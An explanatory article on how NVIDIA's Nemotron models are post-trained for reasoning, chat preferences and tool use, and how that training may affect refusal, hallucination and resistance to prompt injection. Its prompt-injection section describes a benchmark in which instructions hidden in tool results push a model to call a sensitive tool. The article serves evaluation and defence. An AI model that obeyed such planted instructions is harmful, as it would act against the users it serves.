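# Post-training open models for reasoning, chat and tool use, and what it does to refusal, hallucination and prompt injection

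## The models, the training and the three safety behaviours

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a large language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over a huge body of text until the model can predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The pre-trained model can continue a page of prose, but it is an unreliable assistant because it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

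Developers of open-weight models now use post-training to make them reason at length, give answers that people prefer, call outside software and answer from documents. Although none of these aims is about safety, the training adjusts the same parameters that determine whether a model refuses a dangerous request, says it does not know something, or follows an instruction hidden in a web page. It could therefore improve or worsen those behaviours.

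The chip maker NVIDIA is a convenient case because it publishes so much. In its model card for Nemotron 3 Super (the page published alongside a model to describe it), NVIDIA (2026) describes Nemotron as a family of models with open weights, training data and recipes. NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3 in December 2025, in sizes from about 30 billion parameters (Nano) through 120 billion (Super) to 550 billion (Ultra). A 3.5 generation followed from August 2026, and its smallest model needs only 4 GB of memory, according to *NVIDIA、AIモデル「Nemotron 3.5」シリーズを拡充*, from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News (2026).

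### The phrase on the model card

In March 2025 NVIDIA released a small reasoning model with eight billion parameters. Its model card, *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B-v1* (2025), describes a model post-trained for "reasoning, human chat preferences, and tasks, such as RAG and tool calling". Four months later the card for a larger NVIDIA model, *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5* (2025), had almost the same sentence, with "agentic tasks" in place of "tasks". An agent here is a model that uses tools to work through a job in several steps. Each part of the quoted description refers to a different kind of training.

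In reasoning mode, a model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Users of many Nemotron models can switch this mode off. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, NVIDIA reports that the eight-billion-parameter model solved 36.6% with reasoning off and 95.4% with it on. Its scores on a test of tool calling were nearly the same in both modes (63.9% off, 63.6% on), and it did slightly worse with reasoning on in a test of following exact instructions.

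Developers mainly use two techniques to teach a model to reason. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses, often from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it on its own attempts, which are scored automatically, for example against a known answer or a test suite.

"Human chat preferences" refers to qualities such as tone, or how well an explanation suits the person asking, that no such check can score. Preference training pushes the model towards responses rated higher by people, or by a second model trained to imitate people's judgements.

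In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. A company might use RAG to let staff ask questions about a handbook that wasn't in the model's training data. In tool calling, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and supplies its inputs. Outside software then runs the function and returns the result.

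NVIDIA made these models by further training existing assistant models. The eight-billion-parameter model derives from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained for chat. For the 49-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA says it used one preference method for chat, RLVR for reasoning and another preference method for tool calling, and merged several of the resulting checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) into the final model. If such a model refuses less than its parent, one or more of these steps could be the cause.

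### One conversation as the model receives it

The 49-billion-parameter model's card includes a short example. It begins with the system prompt, where whoever deploys the model writes standing instructions. Here it is empty, which leaves reasoning mode on. Next comes a list of two tools, one that calculates a tip from a bill and a percentage and one that converts currency. The user message then asks how much an 18% tip would be on a bill of $100.

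The model then writes its reasoning trace. In it, the model matches the request to the tip calculator, checks that 100 and 18 are whole numbers, as the function requires, and rules out the currency converter. After the trace, it writes the tool call, with the name of the tip function and the two numbers.

NVIDIA's example stops there. In use, outside software would run the function and add the tool result, "18", to the conversation, and the model would use it to answer that the tip is $18. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* has a similar example that includes the model's answer. A weather tool returns "22", the developer's code adds this to the chat, and the model replies that it is 22°C in Paris. According to the documentation, the returned content is always plain text (a string).

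Chat software joins all the messages in a conversation into a single prompt before the model processes them. Hugging Face, the company behind the most widely used library for open-weight models, explains in *Messages and Special Tokens* that the separate messages in a chat window are an abstraction of the interface. A chat template joins the messages and inserts special markers to show where the user's words begin and where the assistant's end, but Hugging Face notes that the result is still "just a sequence of tokens". Formats differ from model to model. In *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA speech model, the template puts the tool descriptions in the system prompt. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) gives a template that instructs the model to put its reasoning and its tool call in one reply, inside separate tags.

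This matters for safety because the model receives text from several sources as one stream. The deployer wrote the system prompt and the tool list, the user wrote the question, and the model wrote the trace, the call and the answer. The tool result came from outside, and in a less trivial case it could be an email or a web page written by a stranger to both the user and the deployer. The markers indicate who wrote what, but the model gives the user's words more weight than a stranger's only to the extent that training has taught it to. Software around the model can block certain tool calls, but it cannot stop the model from treating a sentence in the data as an instruction.

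The switch that turns reasoning on or off can itself be part of the text the model reads. For Nemotron Nano 9B v2, it is a keyword in the system prompt, and NVIDIA notes that the keyword also works in a user message. For Nemotron 3 Super, it is a chat template setting.

### Refusal

A model that refuses well turns down harmful requests and helps with the rest, so measuring refusal takes two rates. The harmful compliance rate is the share of clearly harmful requests that the model carries out. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in the test that the model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a stuck computer process because of the word "kill".

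The harmful compliance rate and the over-refusal rate should be read together, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every request and on the second by refusing none. If harmful compliance falls after a change in training, the over-refusal rate helps to show whether the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of both.

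Testers may make harmful requests directly or disguise them. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get output the model's training would otherwise lead it to refuse. A model may refuse nearly every direct request and still comply with many disguised ones, so a harmful compliance rate means little without a description of the prompts used. NVIDIA acknowledges in the model card for its 49-billion-parameter model that the model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, and advises users to run separate guardrail software alongside it.

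A reasoning model's trace can contain dangerous detail even when its final answer is a refusal, so two testers will report different rates for the same model if one grades the trace and the other grades only the answer.

### Hallucination

People use "hallucination" for several faults which training need not move together.

The simplest kind of hallucination is a wrong fact, such as a false date that the model states from memory. In retrieval, a model can also hallucinate by making a claim that the supplied documents do not support. If a handbook doesn't mention a notice period and the model gives the usual legal minimum, the answer may be correct but still misrepresent the handbook. Tool hallucination means inventing a tool that nobody provided, or using an irrelevant one as if it could do the job. If the user in NVIDIA's example had asked for tomorrow's weather, calling a non-existent forecast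 function would count, and so would trying to get the forecast from the currency converter. A model can also fail to abstain, which means that it guesses instead of saying that it does not know or cannot do something.

A test that recurs in NVIDIA's own reporting combines wrong facts with abstention. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to each model, without documents or tools. The questions ask for short, exact answers that an expert in the field would know. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With *i* for incorrect answers, *p* for partially correct ones and *a* for abstentions, the definition is:

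$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of false statements among the model's responses to questions it failed to get fully right. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues work, uses the same definition in the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a "Non-Hallucination" score on this test, on which higher is better. This is presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 40 correctly, abstains on 47 and gets 13 wrong. It failed to answer 60 correctly, so its hallucination rate is 13/60, or 22%, and its non-hallucination rate is 47/60, or 78%. The 78% is the share of those 60 questions on which the model abstained, not the share of its answers that are true, which is 40/53, or 75%.

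Two more invented models show how the measure behaves. The last column gives the Omniscience Index, a separate score that Jackson and colleagues calculate by subtracting the percentage of all questions answered incorrectly from the percentage answered correctly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Non-hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40 | 13 | 47 | 22% | 78% | 27 |
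| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Knows more, guesses more | 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 70 |

The model that always abstains gets a perfect non-hallucination rate. The third model answers twice as many questions correctly as the first and gives fewer false answers in total, yet its non-hallucination rate is far lower because it guesses on half of the few questions it cannot answer. A rise in this rate during training could therefore come from better judgement about when to answer or from declining more often in general, and readers can tell which only from the accuracy figure beside it. Jackson and colleagues concede that a model that always abstained would also rank high on the index, scoring 0 and placing fourth among the 36 models they tested. No real model came close to doing this, and the one that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

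Models that answer more questions correctly do not always hallucinate less. In the November 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. The best rates are now much lower, with Artificial Analysis listing Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. However, version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

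### Prompt injection

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in a document or a tool result to divert the model from its user's task. Like a jailbreak, it uses text in the prompt to get the model to do something it should not. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who wants output the model was trained to refuse, whereas an indirect injection is a third party's attack on a user who has asked for something ordinary.

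Jailbreaks and injected instructions also differ in content. A jailbreak is an attempt to get output that a well-trained model would refuse to give anyone. An injected instruction may call for something harmless, such as forwarding a file, which would be fine if the user had asked for it. Training a model to recognise dangerous topics would not obviously help it resist such an instruction. The model has to identify who gave the instruction, using only a single stream of text.

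*Nemotron 3 Ultra* introduces a data set for scoring resistance to prompt injection. In each task, the user makes a benign request that requires the model to read something, such as chart notes, a résumé or a support ticket. The returned text contains a hidden instruction to use a different, more sensitive tool that writes or changes data. A fixed rule counts the model as having resisted unless it calls the attacker's chosen tool with the attacker's chosen inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

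A fixed rule needs no judge, but it counts the model as resisting the attack even when the model calls the sensitive tool with slightly different inputs, or becomes confused by the planted text and abandons the user's request. An agent that never calls any tool would have an attack success rate of zero, so a useful test also reports success on the user's own task. Neither figure can be inferred from the other, because an agent can finish the user's task and carry out the attack in the same session, in which case the user may notice nothing wrong.

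In the card for the 49-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA warns developers that the model is open to prompt injection and jailbreaking "as a result of its instruction tuning", because the company explicitly optimised it to follow instructions. NVIDIA adds that the model may retrieve malicious instructions, for example from a website, and that an attacker could run code remotely if an agent lacks proper controls. The explanation is plausible, because training a model to follow the instructions in its input could well make it less selective about where they come from. But none of the ten benchmark results in the card tests whether instruction tuning causes the weakness.

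### The kinds of evidence

To test claims like that one, researchers have gone about it in quite different ways, and the results support different conclusions.

Some developers measure the same model at successive training stages, for instance after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. This shows at which stage a behaviour changed but seldom why, because a single stage mixes many kinds of data. The SFT data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* included about 135,000 safety examples alongside mathematics and code, so a change in refusal at that stage could come from the safety examples or from the other data.

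Researchers without access to intermediate checkpoints can compare a released reasoning model with the model its developer started from, such as NVIDIA's eight-billion-parameter Nemotron with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This comparison covers the models people actually download. It can show that behaviour changed after the further training as a whole, but not how much each part of that training contributed.

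Controlled training can show which part of the training caused a difference in behaviour. Researchers train copies of one model, changing a single thing between them, such as whether the training examples contain reasoning traces, and test each copy in the same way. If a difference holds up across repeated runs, they can attribute it to that change, at least for that model and data. These experiments are usually small because few groups can afford to repeat a commercial recipe many times, and an effect in a small model after a short training run may not carry over to a large one.

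An easier comparison is to run the same model with reasoning switched on and off. Because the parameters are identical in both conditions, this isolates the effect of writing a trace before answering. It doesn't measure how the reasoning training changed the parameters, since the model has been through that training in both conditions. The training could therefore have done a lot of damage to refusal even if the switch makes no difference to it.

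Tests with outside text give the model documents or tool results, and are the only way to observe unsupported claims or prompt injections. Most of them rank finished models that differ in size, age and developer as well as in training, so they are more useful for measuring how large the problem is than for finding its cause.

In repair experiments, researchers add safety examples to the reasoning training and measure whether refusal recovers and whether reasoning gets worse. If a modest amount of safety data restores refusal with little loss in mathematical performance, then a model can learn to reason without losing refusal. This result would not show why refusal declined, because the added data could restore it without acting on the cause.

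## Training a model to reason, and to switch reasoning off

*Llama-Nemotron* (May 2025) was NVIDIA's first published recipe for a switchable reasoning model. The recipe produced three models: Nano with 8 billion parameters, Super with 49 billion and Ultra with 253 billion. (This Ultra is a different model from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which came out a year later.) NVIDIA called them the first open models that let users turn reasoning on and off. NVIDIA has since rebuilt much of the recipe, but it still trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in the same order, first on worked solutions and then on the model's own attempts at problems.

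NVIDIA made Super by shrinking a 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant, and Ultra by shrinking a 405-billion-parameter one, so that they would run on fewer chips. It then trained both further to recover the performance lost in shrinking, and for Ultra this training included 88 billion tokens of pre-training text. Refusal could therefore have changed before the reasoning training began, which complicates any comparison of Super or Ultra with the Llama model it was made from.

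### Copying another model's working

Most of the reasoning traces came from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek first built a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and proper formatting, and gave it no human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and then did SFT on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

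R1 had therefore had some safety training. But a student model could learn little about safety from solutions to mathematics problems, which were a large part of what NVIDIA used R1 to generate.

The mathematics problems came from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. A smaller language model extracted each problem and its final answer from the discussion. NVIDIA removed proofs, which have no short answer to check, and multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, whose answers a model can guess. It also removed problems that closely resembled those in popular benchmarks. R1 then attempted each remaining problem 16 times, and NVIDIA discarded every attempt that failed to reach the expected answer. If the forum gave no usable answer, NVIDIA treated the most common answer among the attempts as correct.

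This filter checks only the final answer, so a trace with a faulty step survives if it reaches the right number, and the student learns to reproduce the faulty step. The check on code was looser still, since NVIDIA describes confirming that R1's programs were syntactically valid but does not mention running them. For general questions without a fixed answer, a reward model, which scores responses as people might, picked the best of several attempts.

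To teach the switch, NVIDIA sampled prompts from the reasoning data and had ordinary chat models answer them without a trace. Each prompt in this part of the data then appeared twice. One copy had the system prompt "detailed thinking on" and R1's long response, and the other had "detailed thinking off" and the short response. SFT minimises the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, over all the examples:

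$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the example response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token given everything before it. The loss falls as the model assigns the example response a higher probability. The two copies of a prompt differ only in the system prompt, so the model can predict both responses well only if it uses the system prompt to determine whether to write a trace.

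### Thirty-three million examples

The full data set for *Llama-Nemotron* contained 33.0 million examples.

| Domain | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2,225,427 | 19,840,970 | 22,066,397 | 66.8% |
| Code | 991,706 | 9,117,177 | 10,108,883 | 30.6% |
| Science | 708,920 | 0 | 708,920 | 2.1% |
| Instruction following | no split given | no split given | 56,339 | 0.17% |
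| Chat | 8,574 | 31,218 | 39,792 | 0.12% |
| Safety | no split given | no split given | 31,426 | 0.10% |
| All | | | 33,011,757 | 100% |

About one example in 1,050 concerns safety. Safety's share of the text is probably smaller still, because R1's traces are long and refusals are usually short. Nearly all of the training signal therefore came from mathematics and code. The safety examples may still have mattered, since a model that already refuses may need only a few to keep doing so.

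The table does not show whether the safety examples contained reasoning traces. NVIDIA mentions these examples in its description of the "reasoning off" data, together with public data on function calling. NVIDIA's blog post about the same data, *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets*, counts how many responses each model contributed. It gives a lower total, about 30 million, but the same number of safety examples, 31,426. It credits exactly that many responses to Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, an older chat model that does not write reasoning traces. If the match is not a coincidence, Mixtral wrote every safety response and none of them has a trace.

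In that case the model was trained on safety examples with reasoning off, while 99.8% of the examples known to have reasoning on were mathematics, code or science. Its training included almost no traces that work through a dangerous request and end in a refusal. The model might still refuse harmful requests in reasoning mode, or it might try to solve them as it would a math problem, so testers need to measure refusal in both modes. NVIDIA later changed its approach, and the safety examples for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include traces with reasoning about safety guidelines.

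The order of training also differed between the three models. NVIDIA first trained Nano for four passes on only the reasoning examples in mathematics, code and science. It added the examples without reasoning in a second stage, and finished with a smaller blend of chat, instruction following and tool calling. Super was trained for one pass on the full data set, with reasoning and non-reasoning examples mixed together. Ultra was also trained on the mixture, but its training became numerically unstable after the first pass and NVIDIA had to restart the optimiser.

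*Llama-Nemotron* reports that Super was worse at following exact instructions after SFT than the 70-billion-parameter Llama from which NVIDIA made it. On IFEval, which uses software to check whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, the original Llama scored 92.1%, while Super scored 81.9% after SFT with reasoning on and 83.0% with it off. NVIDIA attributes the drop to the reasoning-focused SFT and ran a short extra round of reinforcement learning to repair it, after which the final model scored about 89%. The compression could also have contributed to the drop, but the case suggests that training on reasoning can weaken a behaviour that nobody meant to change. NVIDIA noticed the drop because it tested instruction following.

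### Practising with GRPO

NVIDIA used reinforcement learning for reasoning only on Ultra. It argues that a model that copies a teacher can reach only roughly the teacher's level, and has to explore on its own to go beyond it. In preliminary experiments, however, smaller models gained less from reinforcement learning than from copying, and computing time was limited.

The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that is learning to act. Older methods train a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate a response's likely score. GRPO doesn't need this second network. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

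If the group of attempts has rewards $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_G)$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

Suppose that a model attempts a question 16 times, as Ultra did, and gets it right 4 times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong attempt has $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training then makes every token of the correct attempts more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. (The figures use the population standard deviation. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, the estimate depends on the convention, and the sample version would give +1.68 and −0.56.)

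The advantages depend on the difficulty of the question. If only one attempt in 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87. If 15 are correct, each of them gets +0.26 and the single failure gets −3.87. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. When all 16 attempts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

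The full objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(g_{i,t} - \beta\, d_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

where the gain from token $t$ of attempt $i$ is

$$g_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of attempt $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives to a token divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to change this probability too much in one update. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making a token from a correct attempt more than 20% more likely does not increase the objective any further.

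The term $\beta\, d_{i,t}$ penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Here $d_{i,t}$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two models' probabilities are at that token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The trainer calculates the penalty on responses to the training questions. If these are all about science and mathematics, the penalty doesn't directly measure any change in how the model answers a harmful request, so it may not protect behaviours such as refusal.

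Dividing by $L_i$ also weakens the per-token penalty on long wrong attempts. A wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens has the same advantage as one of 1,000 tokens, but that advantage is spread over ten times as many tokens, so each token is penalized a tenth as much. *OR Else* credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with identifying a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses, and with a correction that makes models use fewer tokens.

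### Rewards for the answer and the format

Ultra was rewarded for accuracy and format. For the accuracy reward, a Llama model compared Ultra's answer with a reference answer, which could be a number, a sentence or a whole paragraph. That model could make mistakes, so the accuracy reward was not strictly "verifiable". The format reward checked that Ultra put its reasoning between special tags when the system prompt contained "detailed thinking on" and used no such tags when it contained "detailed thinking off". Reinforcement learning thus maintained the switch that SFT had taught.

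Neither reward measures refusal, so if refusal got worse at this stage, the scoring would not have corrected it.

To keep the questions hard enough, NVIDIA had Super attempt each one eight times and dropped those it got right at least six times. Training moved from easier questions to harder ones. The run took about 140,000 H100 chip-hours, or roughly ten days on the 576 chips NVIDIA used.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ultra with reasoning on scored 66.4% after SFT and 76.0% in its final form. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, scored 71.5%. NVIDIA found that the highest-scoring SFT checkpoint was not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, so it went back to an earlier one.

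### What turning the switch does

Super shows most clearly how the switch affects capability, because its figures can be compared with those of the Llama it came from. AIME25 is the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students, with 30 problems.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Super, reasoning off | Super, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 6.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 |
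| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.8 | 74.0 | 96.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 50.5 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| BFCL V2 Live (tool calling) | 60.4 | 73.9 | 73.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 92.1 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

On AIME25, Super solved 5 of the 30 problems with reasoning off and an average of 18 with it on. Turning reasoning on had almost no effect on its tool calling or on how well it followed exact instructions. With reasoning off, Super scored about the same as its Llama parent on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

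Ultra's results suggest that switching reasoning off does not give back the original chat model. On the 2024 edition of the same competition, Ultra's score with reasoning off fell from 46.7% after SFT to 20.0% in the final version, while its score with reasoning on rose from 74.6% to 80.8%. With 30 problems, the fall is from 14 correct answers to 6, so chance may explain part of it, and NVIDIA had also trained the model on instructions and chat preferences in between. Still, training after SFT appears to have changed how the model answers when it writes no trace, and it could also change what the model refuses in that mode.

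### Nemotron 3 Ultra and graded effort

NVIDIA (2026) released Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. Like Nemotron 3 Super, it has a switch in its chat template that turns reasoning on or off. NVIDIA (2026) released the much smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in August, and NVIDIA's catalogue lists the same setting for it.

By the time NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was taking SFT examples from several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 for mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for competitive programming and GLM-5 for chat. Many examples were now long sequences of tool calls rather than single answers, such as 370,000 conversations in which a model used a computer terminal.

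Reinforcement learning now covered more kinds of task too. *Llama-Nemotron* had separate runs for reasoning, instruction following and chat, whereas Nemotron 3 Ultra had one RLVR stage for all of its environments. An environment is a set of tasks with a method of scoring them. The environments included mathematics, code, web search, office work, tool calling and safety, so this time safety affected the reward. NVIDIA again used a form of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt, and about 512 prompts per batch. It let the model write up to 48,000 tokens per attempt, and later 64,000.

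Users can now choose between no reasoning, regular reasoning and medium effort. NVIDIA introduced medium effort during SFT, using examples that gpt-oss-120b generated in its own medium-effort mode. During RLVR, NVIDIA set about 2.5% of the prompts to medium effort and adjusted the reward on these based on response length. Across ten benchmarks, regular reasoning used about 2.5 times as many tokens as medium effort, whose accuracy was roughly 7% lower.

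The medium-effort prompts in RLVR covered only mathematics, science and code. NVIDIA says the savings generalised to other kinds of task, so it is plausible that refusal carries over too, but only a test of refusal at medium effort would show whether it does.

A user can also set a token budget, which limits how long the model may reason before it answers. To prepare the model for this, NVIDIA cut the reasoning traces in some SFT examples to random lengths but kept the final responses unchanged, so the model learns to give a good answer after an unfinished trace. A tight budget could affect safety if a model decides whether to refuse while reasoning, because the trace might end before the model reaches that decision.

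Other open model families offer the choice differently. OpenAI's gpt-oss has graded reasoning effort within one model, and NVIDIA used its medium mode. Alibaba's Qwen family includes separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models of the same size, and NVIDIA used both to write training data. Comparing two such models cannot isolate the effect of the reasoning trace on refusal, as a switch within one model can.

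### Learning from many teachers at once

As NVIDIA added environments to a single training stage, each one had fewer examples in a batch and provided a weaker signal. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers, mostly from checkpoints of Nemotron 3 Ultra, and used them to train the main model, the student. It calls this method multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and "on-policy" means that the student learns to imitate the teachers on text it has written itself.

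The specialists covered fields such as software engineering, web search and chat. One was trained to resist instructions planted in tool results, and another to abstain when unsure. For areas without a specialist, the teacher was the student model as it stood after RLVR, which encouraged the student to keep its existing behaviour. NVIDIA describes no specialist for refusing harmful requests made directly by users, so the post-RLVR model was presumably the teacher for those refusals, if the training covered them at all.

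The student maximises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_k\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_k(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The first sum runs over the fields, and $w_k$ is the weight of field $k$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_k$ is an average over prompts from that field and the responses $y$ that the student writes to them. At each position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. The fraction compares the probabilities that the field's teacher, $p_k$, and the student assign to the student's next token.

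If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.8, the natural logarithm of the fraction is +0.47, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability were only 0.1, the logarithm would be −1.61, and training would make the token less likely. The objective is highest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every point the student reaches.

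GRPO assigns one reward to a whole response, even one of 10,000 tokens, without identifying which tokens contributed to it. MOPD gives a separate signal for each token. It also needs only one attempt per prompt, because the teacher replaces the group average. NVIDIA found that further attempts brought no benefit.

NVIDIA ran the process twice, training some new teachers from the improved student in between. On GDPval, a test built from professional office tasks, the student's score rose from 28.9 after RLVR to 46.7, close to its teacher's 49.5. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, the student scored 54.0, above its teacher's 50.0. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the student's score rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, below its teacher's 32.1.

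NVIDIA's explanation is that a teacher can only judge what the student writes. The teacher for academic questions had learned new lines of reasoning from many DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions, but the student had never seen them and rarely produced anything similar. On office tasks, the student's final score was 46.7 with a little SFT beforehand on data like the teacher's, and 35.3 without it. The same preparation added only 0.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

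If this explanation is right, it also applies to safety. A teacher that ignores planted instructions can strengthen that behaviour in a student that already ignores some of them, but it would have much less effect on a student that always follows them.

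## Training for chat preference, tool calling and retrieval

Two explanations of inflation can both be accurate while one is much easier to follow. Developers can't score that difference with an automatic check, so they train models on comparisons between responses.

### Scoring several responses

In preference training, one or more models write at least two responses to each prompt, and a judge scores or ranks them. The developer then trains the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one, and may repeat the process with new responses from the updated model.

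People are too slow and expensive to judge hundreds of thousands of pairs, so developers train a reward model to imitate them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, give the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}}$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

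According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA trained the reward model for an earlier family, Nemotron-4, on only 10,000 human-annotated examples, then used it to rank most of its other preference data. At first, NVIDIA had asked an ordinary language model to pick the better of two responses, repeated the question with the order swapped, and kept only the pairs where both answers agreed. On pairs that were hard to tell apart, language-model judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model. Where a prompt had a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem or a formatting instruction, NVIDIA used the known answer or a small program to pick the better response.

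### DPO and RPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on such pairs without running reinforcement learning against a reward model. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy, usually the checkpoint from which training started. Call the better response $y_c$ (chosen) and the worse one $y_l$ (rejected). The calculation begins with a gap:

$$\Delta_\theta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

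Each logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become since the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the scale. DPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta_\theta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however wide it already is. It also treats all pairs alike, whether the rejected response was very poor or nearly as good as the chosen one. NVIDIA found that DPO overfitted as a result and made the model "unlearn" good responses that were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. Even high-quality chosen responses became less likely during training. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap, which can widen while both probabilities fall.

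NVIDIA's alternative, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), uses the size of the difference in reward. (*RPO* has another meaning in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), where it stands for Regularized Preference Optimization, a different method.) The loss in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\Delta_\theta \,\big\|\, \eta\,(r^*(x, y_c) - r^*(x, y_l))\big]$$

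where $r^*$ is the reward model's score, $\eta$ scales the difference in scores, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between the gap the model has and the gap it should have:

$$\mathbb{D}[a \| b] = q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1 - q) \log \frac{1 - q}{1 - p}, \qquad p = \sigma(a),\quad q = \sigma(b)$$

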